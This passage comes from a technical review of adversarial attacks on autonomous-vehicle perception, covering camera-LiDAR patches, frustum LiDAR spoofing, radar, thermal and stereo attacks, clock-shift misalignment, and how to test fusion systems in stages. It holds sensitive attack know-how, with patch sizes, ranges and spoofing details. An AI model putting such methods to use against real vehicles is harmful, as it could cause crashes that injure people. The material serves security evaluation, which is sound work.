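Both terms are averages, and λ sets how heavily changes are penalized. The optimizer keeps strong changes only where they lower the detection scores enough to outweigh the penalty, so the remaining changes form a sensitivity map. If the changes were on average more than three times as strong on objects as on the background, the researchers called the model object-sensitive. Otherwise, they called it globally sensitive, meaning a pattern on the road or a wall could affect the detection of objects elsewhere in the image.

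Four models were object-sensitive. The two globally sensitive ones, BEVFusion-PKU and BEVFusion-MIT, share a name but come from different research groups. Both process images with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image, whereas most of the others use local networks, which combine information from small neighborhoods. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with one of these local networks, its sensitive areas became more concentrated on objects. They show this only with a sensitivity map and do not report a patch attack on the retrained model.

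They then tested two kinds of patch. One measured 2 by 2.5 meters and lay on the road 7 meters ahead of a stationary car to hide everything nearby. The other was 1 meter square, covered about a ninth of the rear of a vehicle driving ahead, and was meant to hide only that vehicle. BEVFormer, which does not use LiDAR, served as a comparison.

| Model | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch on road | Vehicle's score, no patch | Vehicle's score, patch on vehicle |
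|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The drop in mAP from 0.824 to 0.353 in the paper's summary is for BEVFusion-PKU alone. BEVFusion-MIT lost less, and the road patch had practically no effect on the other four models. For BEVFusion-PKU, average precision for pedestrians dropped from 0.990 to 0.242, so the overall figure understates the danger to them.

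The patch on the vehicle worked against all six models, cutting the average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. The researchers counted a detection only if its score reached 0.3, and every model's average fell below that. The averages don't show how many individual frames stayed above the threshold, though, and a tracker may still follow a vehicle that is detected only every few frames. Other objects in the scene were almost unaffected, so the system would appear to an operator to be working normally.

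Fusion provided a little protection. The patch cut the score of the camera-only model, BEVFormer, by 90%, compared with an average of 79% for the fusion models. But part of that gap may come from BEVFormer's design, which differs from the fusion models' in more than its lack of LiDAR.

The fusion models compare less favorably with LiDAR alone. On nuScenes, BEVFusion-PKU has an mAP of 0.679 with both sensors and 0.649 with only LiDAR. Switching off the camera would lower its mAP by about 4% in ordinary driving and make it immune to a printed pattern that only the camera can detect. With the camera on, the road patch lowered its mAP by 57% in the attacked scene.

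The 375 test frames came from only two driving clips, 245 from one and 130 from the other. In each clip, the researchers designed the patch on the first half and tested it on the second. The results show that the patches work on new traffic at the same junction and on later views of the same vehicle. They don't establish a success rate across roads or vehicle types, and frames from the same clip are far from independent trials.

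The patches' effect depended heavily on distance. In a further test with a larger road patch, BEVFusion-PKU lost 59% of its mAP when the patch was 9 meters away, 9% at 9.5 meters and almost nothing at 10. A large patch on a vehicle worked from farther away. In the CARLA simulator, a 1-meter patch cut a vehicle's score by 78% at 15 meters, while a half-meter patch cut it by only 4%. To fill the same share of the image at 40 meters, the 1-meter patch would have to be about 2.7 meters across, which could just fit on the side of a tanker. At 80 meters it would have to be 5.3 meters across, which is taller than the truck.

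For the physical test, the researchers printed a road patch and photographed three people standing near it. They replaced the front camera's images in 30 frames of nuScenes data with these photographs and left the LiDAR data unchanged. The people stood where pedestrians had stood in the original scene, so the camera and LiDAR data roughly matched. The average detection score was 0.673 with the original images and 0.672 with the replacement photographs without the patch, so replacing the images made almost no difference. With the patch, the score fell to 0.217.

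This confirms that the pattern survives printing and photography. However, no LiDAR scanned the printed sheet or the three people, so the test can't show how a complete vehicle would respond. The researchers also did not attack systems that fuse final decisions, such as Baidu's Apollo. They expect the outcome of such an attack to depend on how much weight the system gives each sensor.

### False points behind a real car

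Camera-LiDAR fusion can defend against simple LiDAR spoofing, because a corrupted LiDAR reading is easiest to reject when the camera contradicts it. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) first tried simple spoofing, in which false LiDAR points form a car where the camera sees empty road. It generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion detectors they tested this way. The fourth, EPNET, was easier to fool, probably because nearly 40% of its detections are false even without an attack.

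The researchers next looked for false LiDAR points that would be consistent with the camera image. Because a single camera doesn't measure distance, a car in its image could be anywhere inside a pyramid that starts at the lens and widens through the car's outline. The frustum attack, named after the geometric term for a section of such a pyramid, places false points inside this region, in front of the real car or behind it. The camera detects a car and the LiDAR detects points in the same direction, so the two sensors still seem to agree.

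In one example, a real car 25 meters away returned 238 LiDAR points. The researchers added 20 false points in a random cluster 7 meters behind it, and Frustum PointNet, which expects one object per image detection, reported the car at the false position. The attacker needs only the approximate position of a real object and a clear line of sight to the LiDAR, and doesn't have to tamper with the camera or know anything about the model.

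Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on KITTI data against seven detectors, four of which fuse camera and LiDAR. They used between 2 and 200 false points, placed from 10 meters in front of the real car to 30 meters behind it. For every detector, nearly all cars 15 to 40 meters away were "attackable" with a false object. At 35 meters, the attack could also hide about half of the real cars from every detector except EPNET.

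A car counts as "attackable" if at least one of the tried combinations worked, which is a much easier standard to meet than success on a given attempt. If each of 100 combinations had an independent 3% chance of working, about 95% of cars would count as attackable. Real combinations aren't independent, but the measure is still relevant to an attacker who can pick the best one for each scene. Most detectors needed fewer than 20 false points on average when the attacker could choose the distance.

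The researchers ran the eighth system, Apollo, on simulated sensor data. When false points appeared in front of the car ahead, Apollo braked hard and stopped in its lane. In another simulation, attacking five frames over one second made a car ahead seem to pull away, which could cause automatic cruise control to speed up toward it.

In a physical demonstration against the older Velodyne VLP-16 LiDAR, a laser spoofer behind a parked car fired over the car's roof. It moved a cluster of false points closer and farther away while both the spoofer and the LiDAR stayed still. Against a newer LiDAR with randomized timing, the false points would stay in the camera's line of sight but might no longer form a cluster.

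A stereo system has a similar weakness, which an attacker can exploit without a laser. Changing a pixel's disparity moves the measured point nearer or farther along the same line of sight, so the depth map still lines up with the color image. A check that they overlap will pass even when the distance is badly wrong. Size is a better check. If a car's measured distance increases from 25 to 32 meters but the car doesn't shrink in the image, its calculated size increases by 28%.

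Correct readings can also cause detection errors if they arrive at the wrong time. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes an attack called DejaVu, in which delaying the LiDAR data by a single frame cut the mAP of 3D detection by 88.5%. The LiDAR points were genuine, but the model combined them with an image from a later moment.

### Blurred cameras and false radar points

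Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. It works in darkness and fog but returns far fewer points than LiDAR. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests five algorithms that combine radar with a camera. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate depth.

The researchers altered nuScenes data in software, one sensor at a time. The eight camera disturbances were three ordinary blurs, four kinds of motion blur and distortion from an extra lens. The three radar disturbances gave points the wrong distance, added ghost points or removed real ones. The table compares one strong camera disturbance with the strongest setting of each radar disturbance.

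| Disturbance | RADIANT, mAP | CRN, mAP | Average error of the depth algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 25% lower | 25% lower | 2 to 5 times as large |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | 4% lower | 8% lower | 13–21% larger |
| Ghost points added, half as many as the real ones | 2% lower | 7% lower | 1–2% larger |
| 70% of radar points removed | 3% lower | 3% lower | 2–4% larger |

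Disturbing the camera did much more harm than disturbing the radar. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the algorithms' relying mainly on dense camera features. The detectors often find candidate objects in the image first and keep only the radar points that match them. This filters out many false radar points, but it also means the radar can do little to correct a bad image.

The detection figures may understate the harm done through the camera. The researchers altered images from only the front camera, one of six on nuScenes vehicles. Under nearly all the strongest blurs, both detectors levelled off at about 75% of their original mAP, probably because they had already lost most of what the front camera could contribute while the other five views were intact. An evaluator would need the results for the front view alone to check this.

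The small radar effects are weak evidence that radar is safe from attack. None of the disturbances was optimized against the models, so the experiment measured resistance to certain kinds of bad data, not to an attacker searching for the worst case. The choice of attack made a large difference in LiDAR tests by Hallyburton and colleagues. Simple false cars rarely fooled three of the fusion detectors, but points placed in line with a real car could fool all of them. A radar attacker might likewise place ghost points where the camera already detects an object, so that the software keeps them.

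The study also has no results for camera-only or radar-only versions of the algorithms, so it can't show whether adding radar reduced the harm from a blurred image.

### Comparing the combination with each sensor alone

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared camera-only, LiDAR-only and fused versions of the same detector on data from Waymo vehicles, and the results favor fusion. Without an attack, the two fused versions had an mAP of 0.361 and 0.350, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for LiDAR alone. Under an attack on one sensor, the fused versions usually also did better than the version that used only that sensor.

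Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that fused detectors were not significantly better than a single-sensor model under the same attack. The strength of the attacks may explain much of the difference. Wang, Wu and colleagues note that all their models did very badly under the strongest changes to the full image, so fusion had little chance to help.

The two results also compare the fused system with a sensor under attack, which is a baseline that favors fusion. A fused system can beat an attacked camera and still do much worse than the intact LiDAR alone, so an evaluator needs to compare it with both.

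The test of the road-watching system starts with three versions of the software: one that uses only color, one that uses only depth, and the complete system. The evaluator runs all three without an attack, then while attacking only the color data, and then while attacking only the depth data. The following detection rates are invented.

| Test | Color only | Depth only | Complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
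| No attack | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| Attack on color | 10% | 70% | 25% |
| Attack on depth | 90% | 5% | 60% |

How much of the intact sensor's ability the complete system keeps can be expressed as:

recovery = (complete system − attacked sensor alone) / (intact sensor alone − attacked sensor alone)

All three rates are measured during the attack. A recovery of 0% means the complete system does no better than the fooled sensor alone, and 100% means it does as well as the intact one. In the example, recovery is (25 − 10) / (70 − 10), or 25%, when the attacker changes the color data, and about 65% when the attacker changes the depth data. The complete system finds more tankers than the attacked sensor alone in both cases, but under the color attack it finds 25% of them, while depth alone would have found 70%.

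The same runs must include ordinary trucks, because a system that flags every vehicle would have perfect recovery. Testers should also count withheld identifications separately from misses, because calling an operator is the correct response to altered markings when depth data can show that a tanker is present but not which model it is.

With stereo, the evaluator can attack color alone only by changing the color image in software after the system has calculated the depth map. This test isolates the weak point but doesn't imitate a painted truck. The evaluator should optimize each attack against the complete system, since an attack designed for one sensor's detector may miss weaknesses in the fusion layers. The depth attacks should include errors along the camera's line of sight.

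## Testing attacks that fool several sensors together

An object that fools the camera and the LiDAR together leaves the fusion software with no correct data to use. The usual way of estimating risk does not account for such objects.

Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss 1 obstacle in 100. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 encounters. Now suppose that 0.2% of encounters involve an object that defeats both sensors together 90% of the time. The joint miss rate becomes:

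0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0019

Both sensors miss the same obstacle about 19 times in 10,000, and the rare object causes nearly all of these joint misses. Testing each sensor alone would hardly reveal the problem, because each sensor's miss rate rises only from 1% to about 1.2%. A better warning sign is how often the LiDAR misses obstacles that the camera also missed. That rate would be 1% if the errors were independent, but here it is about 16%.

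If sensors failed independently, adding a third that also misses 1 in 100 would cut the estimated joint miss rate to 1 in a million. But if the object defeats the third sensor as well, the joint rate stays at about 18 in 10,000. The attacker can also raise the share of cases with such an object above 0.2% by putting out more of them. A test therefore has to measure how often the object defeats all the sensors together, the 90% figure here, which means attacking them all at once.

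Some attacks fool several sensors together by using a physical property that affects every sensor, such as an object's shape. Others send each sensor a false signal and make the signals agree. A few leave each sensor's data nearly intact but misalign the data between sensors in time or position.

### One shape for the camera and the LiDAR

Cao and colleagues call their attack MSF-ADV. It reshapes an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, because both sensors record shape.

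In each round of the search, software simulates what both sensors would record from their actual positions on the car, against a background from a real road. It runs both recognition networks and works out how moving each point on the cone's surface would change their confidence that something is there. It then moves the points by at most 2 centimeters along each axis to lower the sum of the two confidences. Random turns and shifts keep the result from depending on a single viewpoint.

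The attack targeted networks from Apollo and Autoware, which both use hand-written rules to combine camera and LiDAR detections. The attackers could ignore those rules because no rule can recover a cone that neither network detects.

The LiDAR side had one step that blocked the gradient. Before the network runs, software divides space into cells and calculates figures for each, such as the number of points and their average height. A point counts as 1 if it is inside a cell and 0 if it is outside, so a small movement usually changes nothing and gives the search no slope to follow. Cao and colleagues replaced the jump with a steep, smooth curve. Along one axis, for a cell of length L centered at c, a point at position u counts as inside to this degree:

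inside(u) = ½ × [1 − tanh(μ × (|u − c| − L/2))]

The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the value is close to 1 well inside the cell, exactly ½ at its edge and close to 0 outside. A larger μ makes the change sharper. Multiplying the values for the three axes gives the point's degree of membership in the cell. Adding up these degrees over all points gives a count that changes smoothly as the cone changes shape, and the other cell figures follow from that count.

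The full method, which uses gradients, hid the cone in 100% of scenes, compared with 8% for random dents of similar size and 9% for a search without gradients after 2,000 tries.

| Test | Object and sensors | Success of the attack | Result with a normal object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects added to recorded road scenes | Cone, bench and toy car; camera and LiDAR | 91–100% of 100 scenes | Always detected |
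| Real road | 75-centimeter cube; LiDAR only | 107 of 108 frames | Detected in 84 of 99 frames |
| Miniature road | Small cone; camera and LiDAR | 18 of 20 positions (17 of 20 with another LiDAR network) | Detected at 19 positions (16 with the other network) |
| Driving simulator | Cone; simulated camera and LiDAR | Collision in 100 of 100 runs | No collisions in 100 runs |

The four tests are not repeated confirmations of one result. The nearly perfect LiDAR result came from testing a cube against an older Apollo network, which also missed an ordinary box in 15% of frames. The researchers later lost access to the test vehicle, so they never put a full-size cone in front of both real sensors.

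Only the miniature test used a real camera and a real LiDAR together. The cone was less than a sixth of full size and stood where the networks detected a normal cone most reliably. Its distance was equivalent to 3 to 3.5 meters at full scale, but a car traveling at 25 miles per hour needs about 7 meters to brake. A rate of 85% or 90% measured at twenty positions also has wide uncertainty.

In the simulator, the car drove toward the same cone on the same road at 30 kilometers an hour in every run, with only small variations. The result shows that the failure can last for a whole approach and end in a crash, but it gives little information about other roads or cones.

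All of these attacks assumed full knowledge of the networks, except in tests of whether an object also fooled networks it wasn't designed for. A toy car designed to fool one pair of networks worked on other pairs about 75% of the time. But the four pairs came from two LiDAR networks and two camera networks, so many of the transfers changed only one network. In the 17 successes in the miniature test, too, only the LiDAR network changed. An attacker facing two unfamiliar networks might do much worse. The researchers also did not test systems that fuse learned features.

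The changes to the cone would be hard to spot. The attack still had a 93% success rate when changes were limited to 1 centimeter per axis, and 76% at half a centimeter. The 105 people surveyed generally found the altered cone as innocent-looking as the original.

### Boards that also defeat radar

Adding radar can stop an attack designed for only two sensors. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier attack that puts a 3D-printed object on a car's roof. The camera network then detected the car in 1% of scenes and the LiDAR network in 51%. The simulated radar detected it in every scene, so the attack never worked under a rule that accepts a detection from any sensor.

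They then designed an object for all three sensors, a piece of cardboard with a printed pattern and metal foil. The pattern affects the camera. The board adds some LiDAR points and blocks others, so its position changes the shape the LiDAR network has to recognize. Smooth metal reflects radar waves like a mirror, so tilting the foil sends them away from the receiver. Radar software discards echoes too weak to stand out from the background, so the board can work by weakening the car's echo without covering the whole car.

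The boards' positions affect all three sensors, so the search sets them first. It then adjusts the boards' tilt, which mainly affects radar, and their colors, which affect only the camera. Finally, it removes parts of the boards that contribute little to the attack. On recorded scenes with simulated radar, the resulting boards hid 94% of the target cars. Boards in random positions hid 1%, so ordinary roadside clutter is unlikely to have the same effect.

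In the road test, a car with all three sensors drove toward a parked sedan, going from 30 meters away to 5 meters away. Near the sedan, two drones held two boards with a combined area of about a quarter of a square meter.

| Share of frames in which the sedan was detected | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 97% | 4% |
| Camera | 99% | 7% |
| Radar | 100% | 0% |
| At least one sensor | – | 10% |

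Multiplying the three miss rates under attack (96%, 93% and 100%) gives 89%, close to the 90% of frames in which all three sensors missed the sedan. So once the boards were in place, the sensors' errors were nearly independent. Multiplying miss rates averaged over encounters with and without the boards gives the wrong joint rate, because the boards raise all three miss rates together. Using separate miss rates for each type of attack avoids most of this error.

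The sensors detected the sedan only within 15 meters. At 5 to 10 meters, at least one sensor detected it in 24% of frames, but these detections were sporadic. Tracking software often treats sporadic detections as false alarms. When the researchers fed the results into Apollo's planning software, the car hit the sedan in both test scenes. Without the attack, it stopped 8 meters short.

An attacker who owns the target vehicle can mount the boards on it instead of using hovering drones, which are conspicuous. The team also tested this approach, disguising the boards as an advertising poster and part of a roof sign on the car. LiDAR then detected the car in 6% of 138 frames, the camera in 1% and radar in none, so all three sensors missed it at the same time in at least 93% of frames. A tanker driver could carry similar boards past the road-watching cameras, but a tanker is far larger than a sedan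 and the paper has no results for trucks.

As with MSF-ADV, the attackers had full knowledge of the software. They also chose the road in advance and designed the boards for it.

An attacker can sometimes fool a system without fooling all of its sensors. Zhu, Miao and colleagues changed the boards' position, tilt and colors separately and compared how much each change moved the fused detection score. In BEVFusion, the LiDAR accounted for 81% of the effect and the camera for the rest. In RRPN, which combines a camera with radar, the radar accounted for 99%. Only a method that merges final decisions had influence spread fairly evenly across its three sensors.

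### Patterns that also appear in a thermal camera

Thermal cameras record long-wave infrared, which every object gives off according to its temperature and surface material. In sunlight, an object's color affects its temperature. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *CDUPatch* that a black surface absorbs about 90% of the sun's energy and a white one about 20%, so a pattern of colors becomes a pattern of temperatures. One argument against Russia's striped trucks, that thermal cameras register an engine's heat and not the color of the paint, is therefore incomplete.

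To use this effect, they printed boards in many colors and photographed them simultaneously with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera. They then trained a small network to predict each color's infrared brightness. With these predictions, an optimizer could adjust a single printed patch based on its calculated effect on vehicle detection in both kinds of image. In one comparison, the patch's success rate in the infrared images fell from 74% to 21% without the predicted infrared brightness.

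Reported success rates range from 58% to 75% across four sets of images and four detectors, compared with at most 11% for plain colored boards. A patch designed for one detector worked on another in 45% to 57% of cases.

Those rates may not measure how often the patch fooled both sensors at once. On the team's own drone images, the patch hid vehicles from the YOLOv5 detector 69.2% of the time in visible light and 73.8% of the time in infrared. The headline rate for the same test is 71.5%, exactly the average of the two, and the headline rate for YOLOv8 is also the average of its two rates. If the headline rate is an average, the share of vehicles hidden in both images could be anything from 43% to 69%. If a patch hid half the vehicles from one camera and the other half from the second, the average would be 50%, but a system that accepts either camera's detection would miss none.

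In physical tests, Long and colleagues put boards 1.2 meters across on car roofs and filmed them from drones. The patches worked from about 10 meters away to 90 or 100, a much longer range than the printed patches in stereo tests. But the researchers report only the range of conditions in which the patches worked, not a success rate for each distance. The heat pattern should also fade after sunset, so results from the one image set of the four that consists of low-light scenes may depend on a pattern that wouldn't exist at that hour.

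Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, try to remove this dependence on the sun by combining materials instead of colors. They start from the law that gives the heat radiation from each square meter of a surface:

j = ε × σ × T⁴

A surface radiates power εσT⁴ per unit area, where T is its absolute temperature, σ is a constant, and the emissivity ε, between 0 and 1, expresses how readily the material radiates. A ceramic with an emissivity of 0.90 radiates six times as much as a coated aluminum with an emissivity of 0.15 when both are at the same temperature, whatever that temperature is. Since a coating can give either material almost any visible color, an attacker can design the visible and infrared patterns nearly separately.

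The formula leaves out reflection. A material that radiates poorly reflects well, so a thermal camera also picks up heat radiation from the surroundings, at temperature Tₛ:

total = ε × σ × T⁴ + (1 − ε) × σ × Tₛ⁴

If the patch and its surroundings have the same temperature, ε cancels out and the pattern disappears. Huang and colleagues assume that the object is warmer than its surroundings, which is reasonable for a truck with a hot engine but less so for one parked overnight.

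MEC-Patch hid 64% to 86% of targets in three sets of recorded images. In simulated snow, desert and night-time city scenes, it hid 54% to 59%, while an earlier patch hid 15% to 21%. Those simulations use the same radiation law that guided the design, so measuring how much the missing reflections matter would require testing real metal and ceramic with a thermal camera.

### False objects on which the sensors agree

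If a system requires its sensors to agree, an attacker who wants it to detect a vehicle that isn't there has to supply matching evidence to each sensor.

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes a way to fool a camera and LiDAR together. An infrared projector would put the image of a person or car into the camera's view, while false LiDAR signals would create a cluster of points in the same place. If the attacker knows or can estimate the sensors' calibration, the false points land on the false image, and the fusion software joins them into one object.

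The researchers tested the idea by editing 400 recorded driving scenes. They inserted a car or a pedestrian from another scene into each one, placing both its image and its LiDAR points 20 to 40 meters ahead. A detection counted only if it had the right class and position and a score above 0.5.

| False object | Detected | Average score when detected |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 176 of 200 (88%) | 0.75 |
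| Pedestrian | 166 of 200 (83%) | 0.56 |
| Both | 342 of 400 (85.5%) | 0.66 |

These results show that the software accepts a well-made copy of a real object, but not that it did so because the sensors agreed, since the paper reports no test in which only the image or only the points were false. Such a test matters because the detector, PointPillars, was originally built for LiDAR alone, and in earlier spoofing research false LiDAR points were enough to make versions of it report a car. If false points alone would also have produced 342 detections here, the attack did not have to overcome any protection from the camera.

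The physical attack would also be much harder than the edited version. Both signals would have to arrive within the same fusion cycle, about a tenth of a second for a typical LiDAR, and stay lined up while the target vehicle moved. Bright sunlight could wash out the projected image. The survey by Khan and colleagues includes a similar simulation of infrared and LiDAR spoofing, again without a physical test.

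It can be easier to make the sensors agree by using a real object, as the frustum attack does with a car that the camera sees. According to Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, the attack also evaded three defenses, CARLO, SVF and ShadowCatcher.

A plywood tanker can fool a camera and a depth sensor together without any false signals. If it has the right size, shape and markings, both sensors correctly measure a real object, so their readings agree. Only details that the builder failed to copy can reveal that it is a decoy. For testing whether agreement between sensors can mislead a vehicle identification system, a good decoy is therefore more practical than a synchronized pair of lasers.

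### Data that no longer match

Fusion software relies on a vehicle appearing in corresponding places in each sensor's data. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes CamoShift, an attack that exploits this in detectors that combine visible and infrared images. CamoShift puts a patch on the vehicle that resembles rust, mud or camouflage. It also moves the vehicle in the infrared image by a small distance that depends on the vehicle's size. The network then combines each image of the vehicle with background from the other image.

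The movement changes how success should be counted. CamoShift succeeded 93.7% of the time against one detector under the ordinary measure, which requires only that the detector miss the vehicle at its original position. The rate fell to 78.4% under a stricter measure, which also requires the detector to miss the vehicle at the shifted position. In about 15 cases in 100, then, the detector still found the vehicle but put it in the wrong place. Across four sets of images and three detectors, the strict rate ranged from 57% to 87%.

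A patch on a truck cannot change where the truck's heat appears in an infrared image. The researchers made that change with software, erasing the vehicle from the image, filling in the background and pasting the vehicle back slightly to one side. They present the shift as a model of the mismatch between two cameras that capture a moving scene at different times. In one set of tests, the camouflaged patch succeeded 44% of the time without the shift and 64% with it. The lower figure better indicates what an attacker who can only paint the truck could achieve. The gain from the shift measures how badly the detector handles misaligned images, whatever causes the misalignment.

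In the DejaVu attack, delaying a single LiDAR frame was enough to ruin 3D detection. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how an attacker can cause such errors by changing the system's clock, without altering an image or a point cloud. Fusion software pairs camera and LiDAR frames by their time stamps, and in this experiment it tolerated a difference of 0.1 seconds. The researchers repeatedly set the master clock back by 0.2 seconds, which made the software pair frames that were out of date or came from different moments. A truck traveling at 20 meters per second moves 4 meters in 0.2 seconds.

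Stereo cameras are even more sensitive to timing. Suppose the two cameras are half a meter apart and a 12-meter tanker drives across their view at 20 meters per second, 40 meters away. If one camera takes its picture 5 thousandths of a second late, the tanker has moved 10 centimeters. The software calculates distance from the shift in the tanker's position between the two images, and this movement makes the shift 20 percent smaller or larger, depending on the direction of travel. The software then reports a distance of about 50 or 33 meters, and the tanker appears to be 15 or 10 meters long.

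An attacker needs access to the network that connects the sensors to reset the clock, and someone standing at the roadside doesn't have it. A timing attack therefore belongs in the test only if the description of the attacker includes that access. But clocks also drift and cables fail, so timing errors are worth testing even when nobody expects an intruder.

An attacker can also break the match by changing a sensor's view. In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented a "Perspective-Shift" attack at VehicleSec, a vehicle security conference. Laskov (2026) writes in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker sticks a particular kind of tape over the camera or the LiDAR. Laskov gives no success rates and doesn't explain the optics, but the attack's name suggests that the tape bends incoming light so that objects appear in a different direction.

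If so, a slight bend would be enough to disturb a stereo system. With cameras half a meter apart, turning one camera's view sideways by a tenth of a degree changes a reading of 40 meters to about 46 or 35, depending on the direction. The stored calibration would be wrong for everything in view, including the road and the buildings, so this kind of attack is easier to notice than a pattern on one truck, provided the system regularly measures the distance to a fixed object.

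### Testing the combination on the road

These attacks hide an object or create a false one. None was designed to make one model of vehicle pass for another, so an evaluator of the road-watching system has to adapt them to that system's task. A single painted tarpaulin could change the tanker's markings and disturb the stereo match, so a test should include patterns optimized for both effects together. A milk tanker with false markings and a pattern that adjusts its measured length to match would test the opposite error.

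The evaluator should save the color result, the depth result and the final identification for every frame of each passage, because overall error rates for each sensor don't show whether the errors happened together. Suppose the color software and the depth software each miss a tanker for half of its passage. A system that accepts a detection from either one never loses the tanker if they miss it in different halves, but loses it for half of the passage if they miss it in the same half.

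Testing for misalignment doesn't require an attacker's pattern. Testers can take recorded passages and delay one camera's images by increasing amounts, or shift them sideways a fraction of a pixel at a time, until the identification fails. They can then compare the delay or shift at which it fails with the smallest one that the system reports as a fault. If the identification fails at a delay of 3 milliseconds but the system reports a fault only at 20, an attacker can use any delay between the two without being reported.

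## Moving from digital attacks to physical and whole-system tests

Testing software on edited recordings shows how it handles altered data, but not whether anyone could produce that data on a road or whether the system would act on the resulting error. Testers answer those questions in stages, from cheap tests of the recognition model to expensive tests of the complete system.

| Test | If the attack succeeds | If the attack fails | Cost |
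|---|---|---|---|
| Edited recordings | The model makes an error on this data | This input doesn't fool this model, but another might | Computer time |
| Simulation | The error can lead to a wrong action, if the simulated sensors are realistic | Later software may correct the error, or the simulator may lack something the attack needs | Computer time and work on modeling the sensors |
| Hardware in the loop | The error survives the product's real computer and timing | Timing or production software may stop the attack | Access to the product's computer |
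| Controlled physical trial | A real object fools real sensors in the tested conditions | The pattern may not have survived printing, distance or that day's light | Materials, vehicles, a closed site and hours of work |
| Whole system | The final decision is wrong | This attack didn't change the decision in these runs | All of the above, plus safety staff and often months |

In hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers feed recorded or simulated sensor data to the computer that the finished product will use. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that links these tests with pure simulation and real vehicles.

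Results from one stage of testing are a poor guide to the next. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) applied 72 disturbances, such as blur, rain and missing LiDAR points, to recordings, then tested those that ran fast enough on a self-driving Volkswagen on a city street. The disturbances were not attacks, but few studies compare the stages so directly. Simulated raindrops caused a mean squared steering error of 0.80 on recordings, yet the car finished the route at the strongest setting. A filter that removes smooth shading caused an error of only 0.10, but the car had a collision. Randomly thinning the LiDAR points removed about a quarter of detections without causing a failure, while noise that removed less than 6% of detections ended in a collision. Each setting seems to have been tested only once on the road, so some of these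 reversals may be chance, but they occurred with both sensors and in both directions.

In the hardware stage, a disturbance had to take less than 33 milliseconds per camera image or 200 milliseconds per point cloud to run live. One snow simulation took about 35 seconds, too long to run live. The whole project required more than 48 hours of driving over several months.

Most published attacks have not been tested on whole systems in physical conditions. Of the 48 studies in the April 2026 survey by Khan and colleagues, only 7 attacked sensor fusion, and some of those manipulated just one sensor. The survey's text reports that 15 studies included real-world tests and that even fewer covered varied conditions. However, its table of test conditions (noon, night, sun, cloud, rain, fog and snow) seems to include more than 15 studies, so the exact count is uncertain. Sixteen of the 48 studies proposed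 fusion as a defense, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they had demonstrated. Khan and colleagues attribute the shortage of physical tests to the cost of closed tracks, safety drivers and instrumented cars. Simulators don't make up for this shortage because most of them can't model effects such as a laser saturating a camera.

### What a pattern loses between the screen and the road

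Printing changes a pattern's colors. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) reports that printed patches came out darker than the digital originals, by an average of 30 on the 0–255 brightness scale. One patch worked on screen but failed after printing. When the researchers accounted for the darker colors and some blur while searching for a patch, they found one that also worked in print.

Limiting an attack to colors that a printer can reproduce may weaken it only a little. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals to hide vehicles from overhead cameras. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colors, then restricted the decals to colors their printer could reproduce. In simulation, this restriction made the attack stronger against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel, and weaker against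 several other models.

Distance is harder to overcome. A camera pixel averages everything inside the area it covers, so fine detail disappears. The number of pattern dots that fall within one pixel, along one side, is:

dots per pixel = R × g / s

The number of dots across the width of one camera pixel is Rg/s, where R is the number of dots along the pattern's side, s is the length of that side in meters, and g is the width of surface that one pixel covers, also in meters. For a 2-meter decal with 256 dots per side and pixels covering 5.6 centimeters, each pixel spans about 7 dots, so the camera can't record most of the detail. In simulated tests from nearly overhead, the attack's success rate fell from 69% at 19–30 meters to 4% at 50–63 meters.

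The same limit applies to the road-watching cameras. With a focal length of 700 pixels, one pixel covers 5.7 centimeters at 40 meters and 11.4 at 80. A camera needs at least two pixels per repeat to resolve a repeating pattern, so the stripes spaced 6 centimeters apart that created false matches at 10 meters would blur into a nearly even gray at 40.

Motion adds more blur. During a 5-millisecond exposure, a truck 40 meters away crossing the view at 20 meters per second smears across almost two pixels. The camera's processing also changes the pattern. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), which compares printed and digital patches, notes that automatic exposure balances brightness against noise. A patch can therefore look different at noon and at dusk even after allowing for the change in light. Turning the patch far enough also greatly reduced its effect.

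An edited recording also gives an attacker perfect timing. Khan and colleagues estimate that someone sending false signals to a camera and a LiDAR would have to synchronize the signals to within roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds.

Even a physical test may leave out part of the problem. For example, one in MSF-ADV used a miniature cone, and one by Cheng and colleagues used only a camera.

### Designing an attack for many views

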